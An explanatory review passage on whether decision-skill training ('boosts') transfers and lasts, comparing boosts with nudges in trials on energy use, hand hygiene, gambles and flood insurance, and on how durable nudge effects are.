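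| Dimension | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Another medical test | A burglar alarm that sometimes goes off by mistake |
| Place | The same classroom | A clinic |
| Time | The same day | Several years later |
| Purpose | Another exercise | A decision about treatment |
| Company | Alone, as in the lesson | With a partner and a doctor |
| Form | A written problem | A spoken explanation |

The other three dimensions concern the skill itself. One is whether learners picked up a fixed procedure or a general principle. Another is whether researchers measure their speed, their accuracy or their approach. The third is how much the task demands of their memory. Someone who is told "use counts for this one" only has to carry out the steps, while someone who gets a letter full of percentages must also notice that the method applies and remember it.

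A test can be close to the training in one respect and far from it in another. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer tested their learners up to 15 weeks after the course, a large gap in time, but the learners were still solving problems for researchers. Because tests can differ from training in several respects, Barnett and Ceci think it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but for many important questions nobody had tested the conditions that matter most.

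### What a sound test needs

To predict whether people will use a skill in ordinary life, researchers need an untrained comparison group, because people also improve through practice, schooling and familiarity with tests. They need to test people after a delay long enough for them to forget, using a task that doesn't look like the lesson. They also must not hint that the task and the lesson are connected, because people get no such hint in ordinary life, for example when they read a letter from the bank.

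It is hard to test a skill without hinting that people should use it. If the same researchers give the lesson and the test in one session, many people will guess that the lesson should help with the test. A long delay makes this less likely, but some people don't come back. Suppose 50 of 100 learners still use a skill after six months, and 20 of the other 50 drop out. Then 50 of the remaining 80 use the skill, or about 63%, so it seems to have lasted better than it did. A comparison group solves this only if similar people drop out of both groups.

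### From the web game to flights and hotels

Callaway and colleagues' tutor taught people to look at the final destinations first in the web game, because the largest gains and losses were there. To test for transfer, they had 297 people train on the web game and then play a harder one, in which they planned an aeroplane's route through a network of airports. The route had five steps instead of three, and each look cost $3 instead of $1. The typical size of the gains and losses doubled at each step, from 1 at the first to 8 at the fourth, then jumped to 32 at the fifth, so starting with the destinations was still a good idea.

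Another 297 people did the same training but had to wait 24 hours before they could play the flight game. A third experiment, with 963 people, used a road trip as the test. In the table, 0 is the score for choosing a path at random, and 100 is roughly the best possible score.

| Training | Flights, same session | Flights, a day later | Road trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on how people decided | 74.6 | 81.2 | 52.2 |
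| Feedback on what they chose | 57.0 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| Practice alone | 57.5 | 57.6 | 43.9 |
| Video about if-then plans | not tested | not tested | 42.4 |

In the flight game, the tutor's group scored 17 points more than people who had practised alone, and 24 points more after a day's delay. Both differences are highly significant. Different people took part in the two experiments, so the larger gap after a day doesn't mean anyone improved overnight. Dropouts probably don't explain the result, because similar shares of each group (16% to 18%) failed to return. But a day is a short delay, and people who came back got a reminder of how the game worked.

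The flight game is also close to the training task, because people still clicked on locations to reveal hidden values. The road trip was much less similar. People played a travel agent in an expensive internet café, typing the names of cities into a search engine to find hotel prices. Each search took four seconds and cost 25 cents a second. The trip had to end in a city with an airport, where one hotel cost $100 and the others at least $320. Hotels in other cities cost $130 to $145. So it still made sense to start searching at the end of the trip, but nobody told them this.

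On the road trip, the tutor's group scored about eight points more than people who had practised alone. Callaway and colleagues had decided in advance to use one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction, and on such a test the advantage is significant (p = 0.023). A two-tailed test would double the p-value to about 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The tutor's group scored only three points more than people who had received feedback on their choices, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.20).

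Only part of the habit carried over to the road trips. By the end of training, almost everyone in the tutor's group looked at a destination first. On the trips they did so 46% of the time, compared with 39% for each of the other two groups that had played the web game and 24% for people who had only watched a video. So most of the difference between the tutor's group and the video group came from playing the game, which doesn't require a tutor.

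Before the road-trip task, the researchers also gave people a strong hint by telling them that the web game was a metaphor for life and asking what they had learned from it and how they could use it to plan a road trip. Callaway and colleagues accept that their result is probably an upper bound on the effect in real life, where the lesson and the decision would not be parts of the same experiment.

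### When the strategy no longer fits

People can also carry a strategy over to problems it doesn't suit. In a further experiment, Callaway and colleagues gave people a new problem for which the tutor's strategy was neither especially good nor bad, and they kept using it. They seem to have learned a specific routine without learning to recognise which problems it suits.

This did little harm in the experiment, but it could do more where the first step matters more than the destination. Callaway and colleagues think researchers should solve this problem before anyone uses such tutors outside the laboratory.

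Written instructions have shown similar limits. Becker and colleagues (2021), in *Encouraging far-sightedness with automatically generated descriptions of optimal planning strategies*, taught people far-sighted planning with computer-generated, step-by-step descriptions. People applied the strategy to a similar task in a different domain, but the effect on more realistic financial decisions was not significant. That effect may have been too small to detect, but the result contrasts with the later mortgage experiment, where the advice was on the screen and people did not have to work out for themselves that a lesson from another task applied.

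### Teaching a general principle

If a strategy for one task doesn't carry over to others, it may be better to teach a principle that applies to many. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught the law of large numbers, the principle that larger random samples are likely to resemble the population more closely.

They demonstrated the law with an urn of gumballs, 70% of them blue, from which they drew samples of 1, 4 and 25. The typical gap between the share of blue gumballs in a sample of size n and the true share is:

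√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n)

This is 46 percentage points for one gumball, 23 for four and 9 for 25. Eating one excellent meal at a restaurant is similar to drawing one gumball.

The training took about 25 minutes. Some of the 347 participants read about the law and watched the demonstration, some studied three worked examples, and some did both. They then wrote answers to 15 everyday problems. In one, a man plays two slot machines for a few minutes and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. Participants answered well if they pointed out that a few minutes is a tiny sample compared with several years.

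| Training | Answers that used statistical ideas | Share of those that used them well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| The rule and the urn | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

Fong and colleagues included the one-sentence definition to test whether a reminder would be enough, and it made hardly any difference. The lessons both brought the idea to mind and improved the quality of people's answers.

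The worked examples all came from subjects such as sport and school results, where people can measure performance. But people improved just as much on problems about lotteries and about personal impressions, such as choosing a college after a short visit. In a second experiment, with 166 students, three groups each studied examples of a different kind of problem, and a fourth group had no training. Again, the trained students had no special advantage on the kind they had studied.

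The training also caused few false alarms. In seven problems the sample was already large, so it was a mistake to complain about its size. Training made little or no difference to how often people made this mistake on four of those problems. On the other three, the rate was about 16% with training and 10% without. These learners were better at telling where their rule applied than the people who had trained with the planning tutor, perhaps because people can check the reason behind the law of large numbers against each new case.

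But everyone took these tests straight after the lesson, and the trained groups knew from their instructions that the law might help. So Fong and colleagues ran a disguised test with 193 men who were taking an introductory statistics course. They phoned a random half in the first week of term and the rest in the last week, claiming to be surveying students' opinions on sport. After two genuine opinion questions, the caller asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season.

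A typical answer was that success makes players lazy. The statistical explanation is that a player who wins the award has probably had an unusually good year, so his next one is likely to be closer to his average. The share of students who gave a statistical explanation rose from 16% to 37%. On a question about why the top batting average is so high two weeks into the season, it rose from 50% to 70%. Two other questions showed no effect, and Fong and colleagues had no explanation for this.

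None of the students suspected a link with their course, which makes this a much tougher test than the road trip. But it doesn't measure retention, because the course was just ending. The students had also spent a term in other classes, some of which may have taught them to think about chance.

### Two weeks later and in another subject

In *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning* (1991), Fong and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers with examples from either sport or ability testing, then tested them either immediately or two weeks later. People tested immediately did equally well in both subjects. Those tested two weeks later did better in the subject they had practised, but even in the other subject they did better than people with no training.

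A principle that seems completely general on the day of the lesson can later become more tied to the examples used to teach it, so a test given that day would overestimate how far the training carries over.

Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, accepted that the improvement was statistically significant but objected that even after training, most college students did not apply what they had learned to the test problems. In the telephone survey, almost two thirds of the students at the end of the course also still explained the rookie's bad season without mentioning chance. The improvement is a good result for 25 minutes of training, but it gives little reason to assume that people who have taken a statistics course will reason well.

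Training in cost-benefit reasoning has produced similar results. In *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life* (1990), Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett taught people to ignore sunk costs, which are money or time already spent that can't be recovered. By this rule, someone who has paid for a cinema ticket and hates the film should leave, because staying won't bring back the money. People who learned the rule from examples about money also applied it to other kinds of cost, and the effects were still detectable about a month later. The later evidence includes people's reports of decisions in their own lives. These are closer than a written test to the aim of improving everyday decisions, but people may not have remembered them accurately.

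Longer education can have larger effects. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, compared how studying law, medicine, psychology and chemistry affects everyday reasoning, and found large effects for psychology and medicine. Students in those two fields spend years learning to deal with uncertain evidence about people, so their training may be closer to everyday problems than a chemist's is. Training that takes years is of limited use to a clinic that has an hour with each patient.

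### Training against particular biases

Other researchers have trained people to avoid specific errors, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits their beliefs. Early courses improved reasoning about the subjects they covered but often didn't help with new problems, unless the training was extensive or people knew that researchers were testing them. One explanation was that people had learned to correct a bias only when something reminded them of it.

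Morewedge and colleagues (2015) reported more encouraging results in *Debiasing Decisions*. In two experiments, each covering three biases, people either watched a training video or played a computer game. The game let them make biased decisions and then gave them personal feedback. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% at both times. People also improved on kinds of problems the training had not covered.

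These percentages compare people with their own scores before the training, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests several times. That practice is less likely to explain the advantage of the games over the videos, since both groups took the tests. The advantage is consistent with the results for planning tutors, where people also learned from feedback on what they were doing.

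Forecasting provides a longer test because researchers can keep asking new questions. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied four years of tournaments, sponsored by American intelligence agencies, in which people forecast world events. Some forecasters took a course of less than an hour that taught them, for example, to ask how often similar events had happened before. Each year, they were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained forecasters.

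The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is:

(f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.09. If untrained forecasters averaged 0.20, an 8% improvement would lower the average to 0.184. That is like reducing a typical error from 45 to 43 percentage points. The gain is modest, but it could be worth a lot to an agency that makes thousands of forecasts.

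The forecasters used the training over many months and on topics that the course could not have covered. But the purpose stayed the same. They had signed up to make forecasts and knew the course was meant to help them do so. The study doesn't show whether their everyday estimates, such as how long a kitchen renovation would take, also became more realistic.

### An unannounced business case

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether training carries over without a reminder. They gave 290 graduate students a single session of training that had reduced confirmation bias in the laboratory. The students also had to solve a business case for their studies, and nobody told them it was connected to the training. Because of their timetables, some trained before the case and others after it.

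The researchers modelled the case on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a launch in cold weather. Students had to decide whether a racing team whose engine had failed in some earlier races should compete on a cold day. The link between failures and temperature becomes clear only when someone also looks at the races without failures, and a person who already favours racing has little reason to look at them.

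Students who had done the training were 29% less likely to choose the worse option. Their written answers suggest this was because they were less inclined to look only for evidence in favour of racing. The test had a comparison group, the task looked new, and students weren't told it was linked to the training, so it meets most of the requirements for a sound test of transfer.

Two weaknesses remain. The timetable determined who trained first, rather than random assignment of individual students, so the groups could have differed in other ways. Each student also made only one decision, in a case where success depends heavily on avoiding the bias the training covered. Many real decisions go wrong for several reasons at once, so training against one of them may help less.

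Truong (2022) ran a replication with a different bias, the conjunction error. In the Linda problem, people read about a woman who sounds like an activist, and many judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This is an error because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Truong taught people with Venn diagrams, which show one group inside another, and tried to hide the purpose of the training. The lesson still carried over. The test problems were also probability puzzles, so this is nearer transfer than in the business case.

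In a review of the field, *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (2021), Korteling and colleagues found only 12 studies that had adequately tested whether the effects of bias-mitigation training lasted at least two weeks. Only one of these had also adequately tested transfer to different tasks and settings. Eleven of the 12 used games or videos, and many covered the same biases. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to expect such training to improve real decisions substantially.

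*Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) likewise describes earlier gains as fairly modest and usually lasting a few weeks. But with so few long follow-ups, it is hard to tell how often a gain wore off and how often researchers stopped checking.

### Why people don't use what they have learned

*Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, divides the process into three stages: recognising that something one knows is relevant, recalling it, and applying it to a new case. Learners who understand all this may still not think it worth the effort.

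There is strong evidence that people commonly fail to recognize when an idea they already have applies. Fong and colleagues asked people why a traveller who returns to a restaurant after a superb first meal is usually disappointed. Only 5% of students with no training in statistics mentioned chance. When the researchers changed the story so that the traveller couldn't read the menu and chose dishes by dropping a pencil on it, 50% did. The students already had the idea, but needed something in the story to bring it to mind.

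Recognition isn't enough, however. Mentioning the pencil did not improve the quality of people's statistical answers, which depended on how much statistics they had studied. In the road trip experiment, people had just written about how to use their lesson on a road trip, yet more than half of the tutor group's first searches were not for an airport city. They knew the lesson was supposed to help, but perhaps they could not turn "look at the edge of the web first" into "look up the airport hotels first", which would be a failure at the last stage.

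Forgetting seems to matter less over a day than over several weeks. The tutor's group still had a large advantage in the flight game after 24 hours, but the students who learned Bayes' theorem had lost part of their skill after four weeks. In Fong and Nisbett's experiment, performance fell most after the delay in the subject that people had not practised. This suggests that people can remember a rule and still lose some of their ability to see where else it applies.

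Lack of motivation is the hardest explanation to test in these experiments, because most participants received money for taking part and often a bonus for doing well. They had also agreed to spend half an hour on decisions that somebody else had chosen. At home, a person who knows how to check a website or convert a percentage may be tired, in a hurry or happy with a rough guess, so paid experiments will tend to underestimate the problem of low motivation.

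Researchers could find out why people fail a transfer test by giving them different kinds of help. People who succeed after a hint that an earlier lesson is relevant had not recognised the situation. Those who need to hear the steps again had forgotten them. Those who succeed when offered a larger reward knew what to do but had not thought it worthwhile. Course designers could then decide whether to change the examples, add a refresher lesson or make the strategy easier to use.

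### Varied examples and mixed practice

Giving people several examples is the best-supported remedy for poor recognition. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested this in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983) with a puzzle about a tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, so the doctor has to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Before the puzzle, people read a story about a general who attacks a fortress by dividing his army and sending small groups along several roads.

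Few people saw the connection without a hint. *Transfer* reports that giving people a second story with the same structure but a different setting helped, while stating the principle, asking people to summarise it or adding a diagram did not. People can't tell from one story which details matter, but a second lets them see that the armies and roads are incidental and that the important feature is several weak forces meeting at one point.

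A planning tutor could apply this by using a web, a road map and a choice of careers in the same course, instead of ten rounds of one game. But if starting with the final outcome were the right strategy in all three, learners would still not practise recognising when it is wrong. That practice seems more urgent than variety, because people in one experiment kept using the strategy where it had no particular advantage.

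Mixed practice could help people learn when to use each strategy. In mathematics, pupils usually do a page of one kind of problem at a time, so they know which method to use before they read the question. *Transfer* describes a trial by Rohrer and colleagues in 54 middle-school classes, some of which got worksheets that mixed kinds of problem. The pupils practised for about five months and took a surprise test a month later. Those with the mixed worksheets got 61% right, compared with 38% for the others.

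The test used new problems of familiar kinds, so it did not measure far transfer. But it did require pupils to choose a method, as learners of a decision strategy must. *Transfer* adds that mixed practice works best once people have a basic grasp of each method, and that it usually makes them do worse during practice. A designer who judged a course by practice scores might therefore reject the better version.

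Designers also have to be careful about what they add to hold people's interest. *Transfer* describes experiments in which people who read about lightning did worse on transfer problems if the text included entertaining but irrelevant facts, such as that golfers are prime targets. A story about a shopkeeper may help if her problems illustrate the rule, but unrelated details about her life probably won't.

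### If-then plans and practice on the real task

Even learners who can recognise the right situation for a strategy may not think of the strategy when that situation arises. An if-then plan is meant to solve this by linking the strategy to a specific cue, such as "If a doctor gives me a test result, then I will ask how many people out of 1,000 get the same result." The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer developed the technique, and in *Implementation Intentions* (1999) he reviewed evidence that such plans make people much more likely to act on their goals.

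In the road trip experiment, people who watched a video about if-then plans got the lowest score. This doesn't count against the idea, because they had not learned the planning strategy and so had nothing useful to put in the "then" part. A proper test would teach everyone the strategy, have half of them make an if-then plan for using it, and compare the two groups weeks later. If-then plans work only for situations that people can foresee, so they suit a test result or an unfamiliar website better than "any decision in which the distant consequences matter most".

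Callaway and colleagues suggest avoiding the need for far transfer by training people on the tasks they will actually face. For example, an app can compare the websites and programs people open with the task they have chosen to work on. It gives them negative feedback when they get distracted and positive feedback when they return to the task. People practise during their own work, so they don't have to carry over a lesson from a training game.

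A simulation can be simpler than the real task as long as it keeps the features that make the strategy work. In another experiment, Callaway and colleagues found that the training task had to be complex enough to capture the essential structure of the real one, but that adding more complexity brought diminishing returns. A mortgage simulator, for example, would need rates that change over time and a balance that falls as the borrower repays it, but it could probably leave out most of the paperwork.

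Training on the real task gives up some of the transfer to other situations that a long-term boost was supposed to offer. An app that trains people to concentrate at a computer may do nothing for them in a meeting, and a recruiter who practises with one company's software may have to start again at the next. This matters little for a decision that people make every week in much the same form, but it matters more for decisions about a mortgage or a serious diagnosis, which come up too rarely for people to learn by making them.

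## Boosts and nudges tested side by side

Most trials of boosts compare people who learned a skill with people who didn't. A government choosing between a boost and a nudge also needs to know which works better for the same problem. Few researchers have tested both in one trial, and those few used very different kinds of boost.

| Setting | Sample | Boost | Nudge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
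| Student dormitories | 65 residents | Weekly energy-saving tips, read by phone | Comparison with other residents, and a pledge to save 10% | Electricity and warm water over 29 weeks |
| Dutch hospital | 348 occasions for cleaning hands, on three wards | Posters giving infection risks as counts | Posters presenting clean hands as care for the patient | Hand cleaning over four weeks |
| Gambles, US and Serbia | 1,009 and 414 people | A lesson in calculating expected value | Showing the expected values, or saying which option was most popular | Choices straight afterwards |
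| Gambles, Italy | 389 people | The same lesson | Showing the expected values | Choices straight afterwards |
| Flood insurance, online | 320 people | A short text on reading percentages as counts | The risk over 30 years, with or without pictures of floods | What people would pay, in one survey |

Only the gambling trials taught a decision strategy and made sure people could carry it out. The hospital and flood boosts were short pieces of information, much like the educative nudges Sunstein describes. The dormitory boost was in between, because it gave people a growing collection of rules for using a fridge, a stove or a shower.

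### Electricity in student dormitories

The dormitory trial ran from November 2021 to June 2022. All residents could see their own energy use online and had access to energy-saving tips, but the researchers presented these in three ways. One group got a plain table of their use and a list of links to tips. The nudged group got the same links, a graph comparing their use with the average, and a progress bar for the 10% goal. The boosted group got the plain table and stickers for their appliances, each with a code that opened a new tip every week.

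Boosted residents used about 6% less electricity than residents given plain information, and nudged residents used about 20% more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Boosted residents used roughly 22% less than nudged residents, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005). Warm water use did not differ significantly between the groups over the whole trial.

The nudged group used a fifth more electricity than people who had only a table and some links, which is surprising because comparisons with neighbours usually reduce energy use slightly. The nudge may have backfired, but the groups may also have differed from the start. Each had only about 22 people, so a few heavy users could raise a group's total, and the researchers had no record of the residents' electricity use before the trial. They also found a significant gap between the boosted and nudged groups in the first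 four weeks, when the boosted residents had seen only a few tips.

Changes within each group give the boost some further support. Electricity use fell in both groups up to week 8, then rose again among the nudged residents but stayed low among the boosted ones. But some students may still have been away in week 8, which came straight after the winter holidays, so it is a poor starting point for measuring a rebound.

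This trial tried to measure competence as well as behaviour. Boosted residents opened far more of the tips than the others did. They also scored highest on a final measure of energy-saving competence, but only 31 people completed the final survey, and the boosted group's lead could easily be due to chance. Boosted residents became more confident that they could save energy, but that result comes from just seven people. The skill did not seem to carry over to warm water. During the first 12 weeks, when the researchers tried to influence only electricity use, the boosted group used no less warm water than the others.

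The tips continued until the end of the trial, so the trial can't show whether the boost's effect would have lasted without them. It does show that a boost can hold people's attention for months, which matters because boosts depend on people's cooperation.

### Clean hands on three hospital wards

In 2019, researchers hung posters on two wards of a Dutch hospital and later removed them. A third ward had no posters. The nudge used the slogan "in good hands" to present hand cleaning as part of caring for a patient. The boost was to inform nurses that one in 20 patients catches an infection in hospital, and that infections with a resistant bacterium had halved in two American hospitals after staff cleaned their hands more often. An observer followed nurses and recorded whether they cleaned their hands when the rules required it.

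Behavioral Scientist's *Building the Behavior Change Toolkit*, the researchers' own account, gives these rates:

| Ward | With the posters up | A week later, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge | Almost 90% | 75% |
| Boost | 77% | 80% |
| No posters | Between 55% and 61% in both rounds | |

Before the posters, all three wards had rates between 44% and 57%. The nudge had the larger immediate effect, raising the rate by about 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for the boost. A week later, the boosted ward was slightly ahead.

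This is the result that best fits the theory that boosts outlast nudges, but it rests on very few observations. In the last round the observer recorded 67 occasions, or about 22 per ward, so the difference between 75% and 80% is about one occasion of hand cleaning. When the researchers compared the wards with posters to the ward without, neither the boost nor the nudge had a statistically significant effect in that round. The boost looked more durable only when they analysed each ward separately, which leaves out the comparison group.

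The observer also knew which ward had which poster, and the nurses could see someone watching them. Each condition had only one ward, so anything else that happened on a ward that month would look like an effect of its posters.

The trial didn't test whether nurses who saw the boost poster better understood infection risks. They already knew that dirty hands spread infections, and both posters listed the same five moments for cleaning hands. The researchers accept that a nurse who reacted only to the boost's slogan, "prevent infections", had been nudged. If the nurses reacted that way, the trial compared two posters, one of which had a longer-lasting effect.

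### Choosing between gambles

The strongest results for a taught strategy come from online experiments with money. Franklin, Folke and Ruggeri (2019), in *Optimising nudges and boosts for financial decisions under uncertainty*, gave people a series of choices between a guaranteed amount and a gamble. One choice was between a guaranteed $200 and a 25% chance of $910. The gamble's expected value is 0.25 × $910 = $227.50, so it pays more on average.

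People in the boost group learned how to calculate an option's expected value and had to solve three practice problems correctly before continuing. A second group saw the expected values next to the options. A third read that the better option was the most popular, and a fourth got no help.

In the American sample, the lesson worked best when people were choosing between gains, and showing the expected values worked best for losses. Telling people what was popular did little overall. Franklin and colleagues designed the test so that the gamble was always the better choice for gains and the certain option was always better for losses. The lesson might therefore have taught people to judge gambles, or it might only have made them more willing to gamble.

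Folke, Bertoldo and colleagues (2021) settled this in *Boosting promotes advantageous risk-taking* by adding the missing combinations. With 389 Italians and 16 choices, they found that the lesson beat the display for both gains and losses. Its advantage was large when the gamble was the better option and small or absent when the certain amount was better, so people who had learned to calculate took more risks mainly when they should, as expected of someone with that skill.

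The lesson's advantage over the display is surprising, because the display gave people the answer. Practice may have helped the lesson group understand why the number mattered. But in the earlier trial, the lesson also included advice to choose the option with the highest expected value and an explanation of why this pays off overall, so part of its effect may have been persuasion. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the display group the same advice without teaching them the calculation.

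The practice problems could also have made the lesson look more effective than it was. Anyone who found them too hard and gave up would have left the boost group, while people with equally weak arithmetic stayed in the other groups.

Most of the choices were hypothetical. In the Serbian sample, Franklin and colleagues added two for real money, worth a few euros at most:

| Chose the better option | No help | Popular choice | Expected values shown | Lesson |
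|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 28% | 25% | 24% | 46% |
| Loss | 76% | 73% | 81% | 77% |

The lesson had a large lead on the gain question, but that was only one question, and the statistical models left some doubt about whether the lead was reliable. Most people chose well on the loss question without any help.

Both teams counted a choice as good if it had the higher expected value. This standard suits someone who faces many small gambles, but a person who needs $200 for rent this week has good reason to take the certain money and would lose a point for it. Among Americans who had already made the better choice before the lesson, those who took the lesson scored slightly lower on gains than those who got no help. The lesson therefore seems to have been most useful to people who were not already choosing by expected value.

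These trials come closest to comparing a real long-term boost with a nudge, but people made their choices minutes after the lesson. The nudged groups also had help with every choice. A simple extension would bring everyone back a month later and give them new gambles with no display or reminder.

### Flood insurance and the meaning of success

In one trial the boost seemed to make matters worse. Bradt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, asked people to imagine owning a house near the American coast with a 1% annual chance of a flood causing $75,000 of damage, and then to state the most they would pay for insurance. The expected loss is 0.01 × 75,000 = $750 a year, or $62.50 a month.

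The boost was a short explanation of how to read a probability as a count, followed by a description of the risk as 1 in 100. One nudge added the chance of at least one flood in 30 years:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

The other nudge gave the same figure after showing people pictures of floods and telling them about recent hurricanes.

| | Would buy or might buy | Average offer per month, everyone | Average offer, possible buyers only |
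|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 89% | $58.30 | $65.39 |
| Boost | 81% | $49.63 | $60.97 |
| Nudge with pictures | 99% | $71.46 | $72.51 |

After adjusting for people's backgrounds and beliefs, Bradt estimated that the boost lowered offers by about $11 a month and the nudge with pictures raised them by about $12.50, though the evidence for the boost's effect is weaker. The 30-year figure on its own had no clear effect compared with no intervention. Bradt concludes that nudges are the better way to increase demand for flood insurance.

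That conclusion follows if the aim is to sell more insurance. But a boost is supposed to help people judge the risk for themselves, and some may decide not to buy. Among possible buyers, the boosted group's average offer was the closest to the expected loss of $62.50, while the average for people who had seen the pictures was $10 above the expected loss. This doesn't prove that the boosted group understood the risk better, since an average can hide large errors in both directions. When everyone is included, the boosted group's average was the furthest from the expected loss.

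The expected loss is also an imperfect standard, because many people would sensibly pay more than $62.50 a month to avoid a $75,000 bill. Bradt could have tested people's understanding directly by asking them to estimate the chance of a flood over ten years or to compare two policies. Without such a test, a trial that scores a boost by how many people do what the government wants will make the nudge look better whenever informed people disagree with the government. Bovens's breast screening example raised the same problem.

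The boost was also much shorter than the 25-minute lessons on the law of large numbers that Fong and colleagues tested. Bradt suggests the explanation may have stressed how small the risk was and led people to ignore it. The result is a reason to be careful about presenting small risks as counts, but it is weaker evidence about courses that teach people to reason with them.

### Adding reflection to a nudge

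Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Nudge plus* proposes nudges with a built-in prompt to reflect. For example, a canteen could put the vegetarian dish first on the menu and also ask customers how they want their lunch to affect the climate. Ordinary nudges work without people thinking much about them, and Thaler and Sunstein expected any reflection to come afterwards.

In *Sustainable dietary choices improved by reflection before a nudge*, Banerjee and colleagues compared this idea with a boost, a prompt to reflect and ordinary nudges in an online experiment on food choices with 3,074 people in the United Kingdom. They found that reflecting before a nudge made people's choices more sustainable. This is the largest trial comparing boosts and nudges, but choosing from an on-screen menu is easier than giving up a favourite dish in a restaurant.

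Getting people to reflect first doesn't always make a nudge work better. *Immediate backfire?* describes an experiment with 611 people in the United Kingdom who pledged to choose sustainable food. Some then picked a nudge to help them keep the pledge, while others got a combined version of the pledge and a nudge. The researchers found that a nudge after a pledge could backfire, depending on how strongly people intended to eat sustainably in the near future. People who have just made up their own minds may resent being steered. If so, letting them choose the nudge would be safer, and would also make it a form of self-nudging.

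Banks can combine the approaches at low cost. In *Combining nudges and boosts to increase precautionary saving* (2022), researchers redesigned a large bank's application form for savings accounts to include several nudges and boosts. They also wrote an electronic message explaining how small risks add up over time. In a randomised trial, these changes raised the number of people opening an account by 25–40%, and some of the effects were concentrated among poorer households.

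That is a practical success, but it doesn't show which approach works better. When a form combines several nudges and boosts, we can't tell which ones mattered, and opening an account doesn't show that people understand risk any better. A bank may not care, but a researcher who wanted to know would need four groups: one with only the nudges, one with only the boosts, one with both and one with neither.

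### Do nudges wear off?

Advocates of boosting expect a nudge's effect to fade once the nudge ends, and it often does. *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?* (Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026) reviews nudges that tell people how they compare with others. These messages raise charitable giving, savings, tax compliance and voter turnout in the short run, but the effects don't last after the messages stop. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which the average effect was 0.7% smaller for each extra day of follow-up. At that rate the effect would vanish within a year or two, but the estimate is imprecise and also consistent with no fading.

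Many American energy companies send customers a Home Energy Report, a letter that compares their energy use with their neighbours'. Customers who get it cut their use by one or two per cent in the first year, and most of that early saving remains two years after the letters stop. The letter would therefore seem to be a boost by the reversibility criterion, under which behaviour goes back after a nudge ends but not after a boost does.

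Brandon and colleagues found a clever way to test what lasts. When a customer moved house, the company stopped sending the letters but could still measure the electricity used in the old home. The new residents had never received a letter, so any saving that remained must have come from something left in the building. The reasoning is:

saving before the move = change in the resident + change in the home

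saving after the move = change in the home

Using 38 field experiments and nearly 140,000 homes whose residents moved, Brandon and colleagues estimated a saving of 2.1% before the move. After the move, 52% of it remained, so about 1.1 percentage points came from the home and the other 1.0 came from the person who left. They think the first residents had bought things like efficient light bulbs, door sweeps and weather strips for the windows.

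The calculation depends on three assumptions:

1. The letters didn't affect who moved out.
2. They didn't affect what kind of person moved in.
3. The equipment stayed in the home.

The first two are plausible for a letter that changes energy use by 2%. The third may be less secure, because some people take their light bulbs with them. If they do, equipment accounts for more than half of the saving and habits for less than half.

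An earlier study found that customers who got the letters were hardly more likely to join their energy company's efficiency programmes. This doesn't rule out equipment, because few people would fill in a form to get a small subsidy for a door sweep. Equipment explained most of the saving in homes with electric heating, but habits explained most of it in rented homes, where residents have less reason to pay for improvements.

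This is a problem for the reversibility criterion, because half of the change continued in homes where nobody had learned anything. A researcher who looked only at electricity bills would see a lasting change and might conclude that the letters had taught people something. Defenders of the criterion can fairly reply that it requires everything else to stay the same, and new insulation changes the home. But then researchers have to find out why an effect lasted before they can apply it.

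The other half isn't clear evidence of a boost either. Brandon and colleagues group habits and skills together, so a resident who has learned how to run the heating efficiently counts the same as one who switches off the lights without thinking. To tell skills from habits, researchers would have to test what the residents know.

The results also point to a simple reason why some nudges last. After a letter about energy, someone can buy a better light bulb once and save electricity for years, whereas someone who gets a letter about voting has to vote again at every election. Brandon and colleagues therefore suggest pairing nudges with a lasting change, such as an option to vote by post in future elections. Because a one-off purchase can make a nudge's effect last without any teaching, a boost has the clearest potential advantage where people have to make a fresh decision each time.

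### How large are the effects of nudges?

The effects of nudges provide a benchmark for boosts. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined hundreds of results and reported an average nudge effect of d = 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.43 would put the average nudged person ahead of about 67% of people without the nudge.

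Critics replied that many failed trials had never appeared in print. Suppose a nudge has no effect, and researchers test it in many small trials with 50 people in each group. Chance alone gives each result a standard error of:

√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2

With a standard error of 0.2, a positive result is statistically significant only if it is above about 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.39. If journals published only those results, the average effect in a literature review would be at least 0.39, even for a nudge that does nothing.

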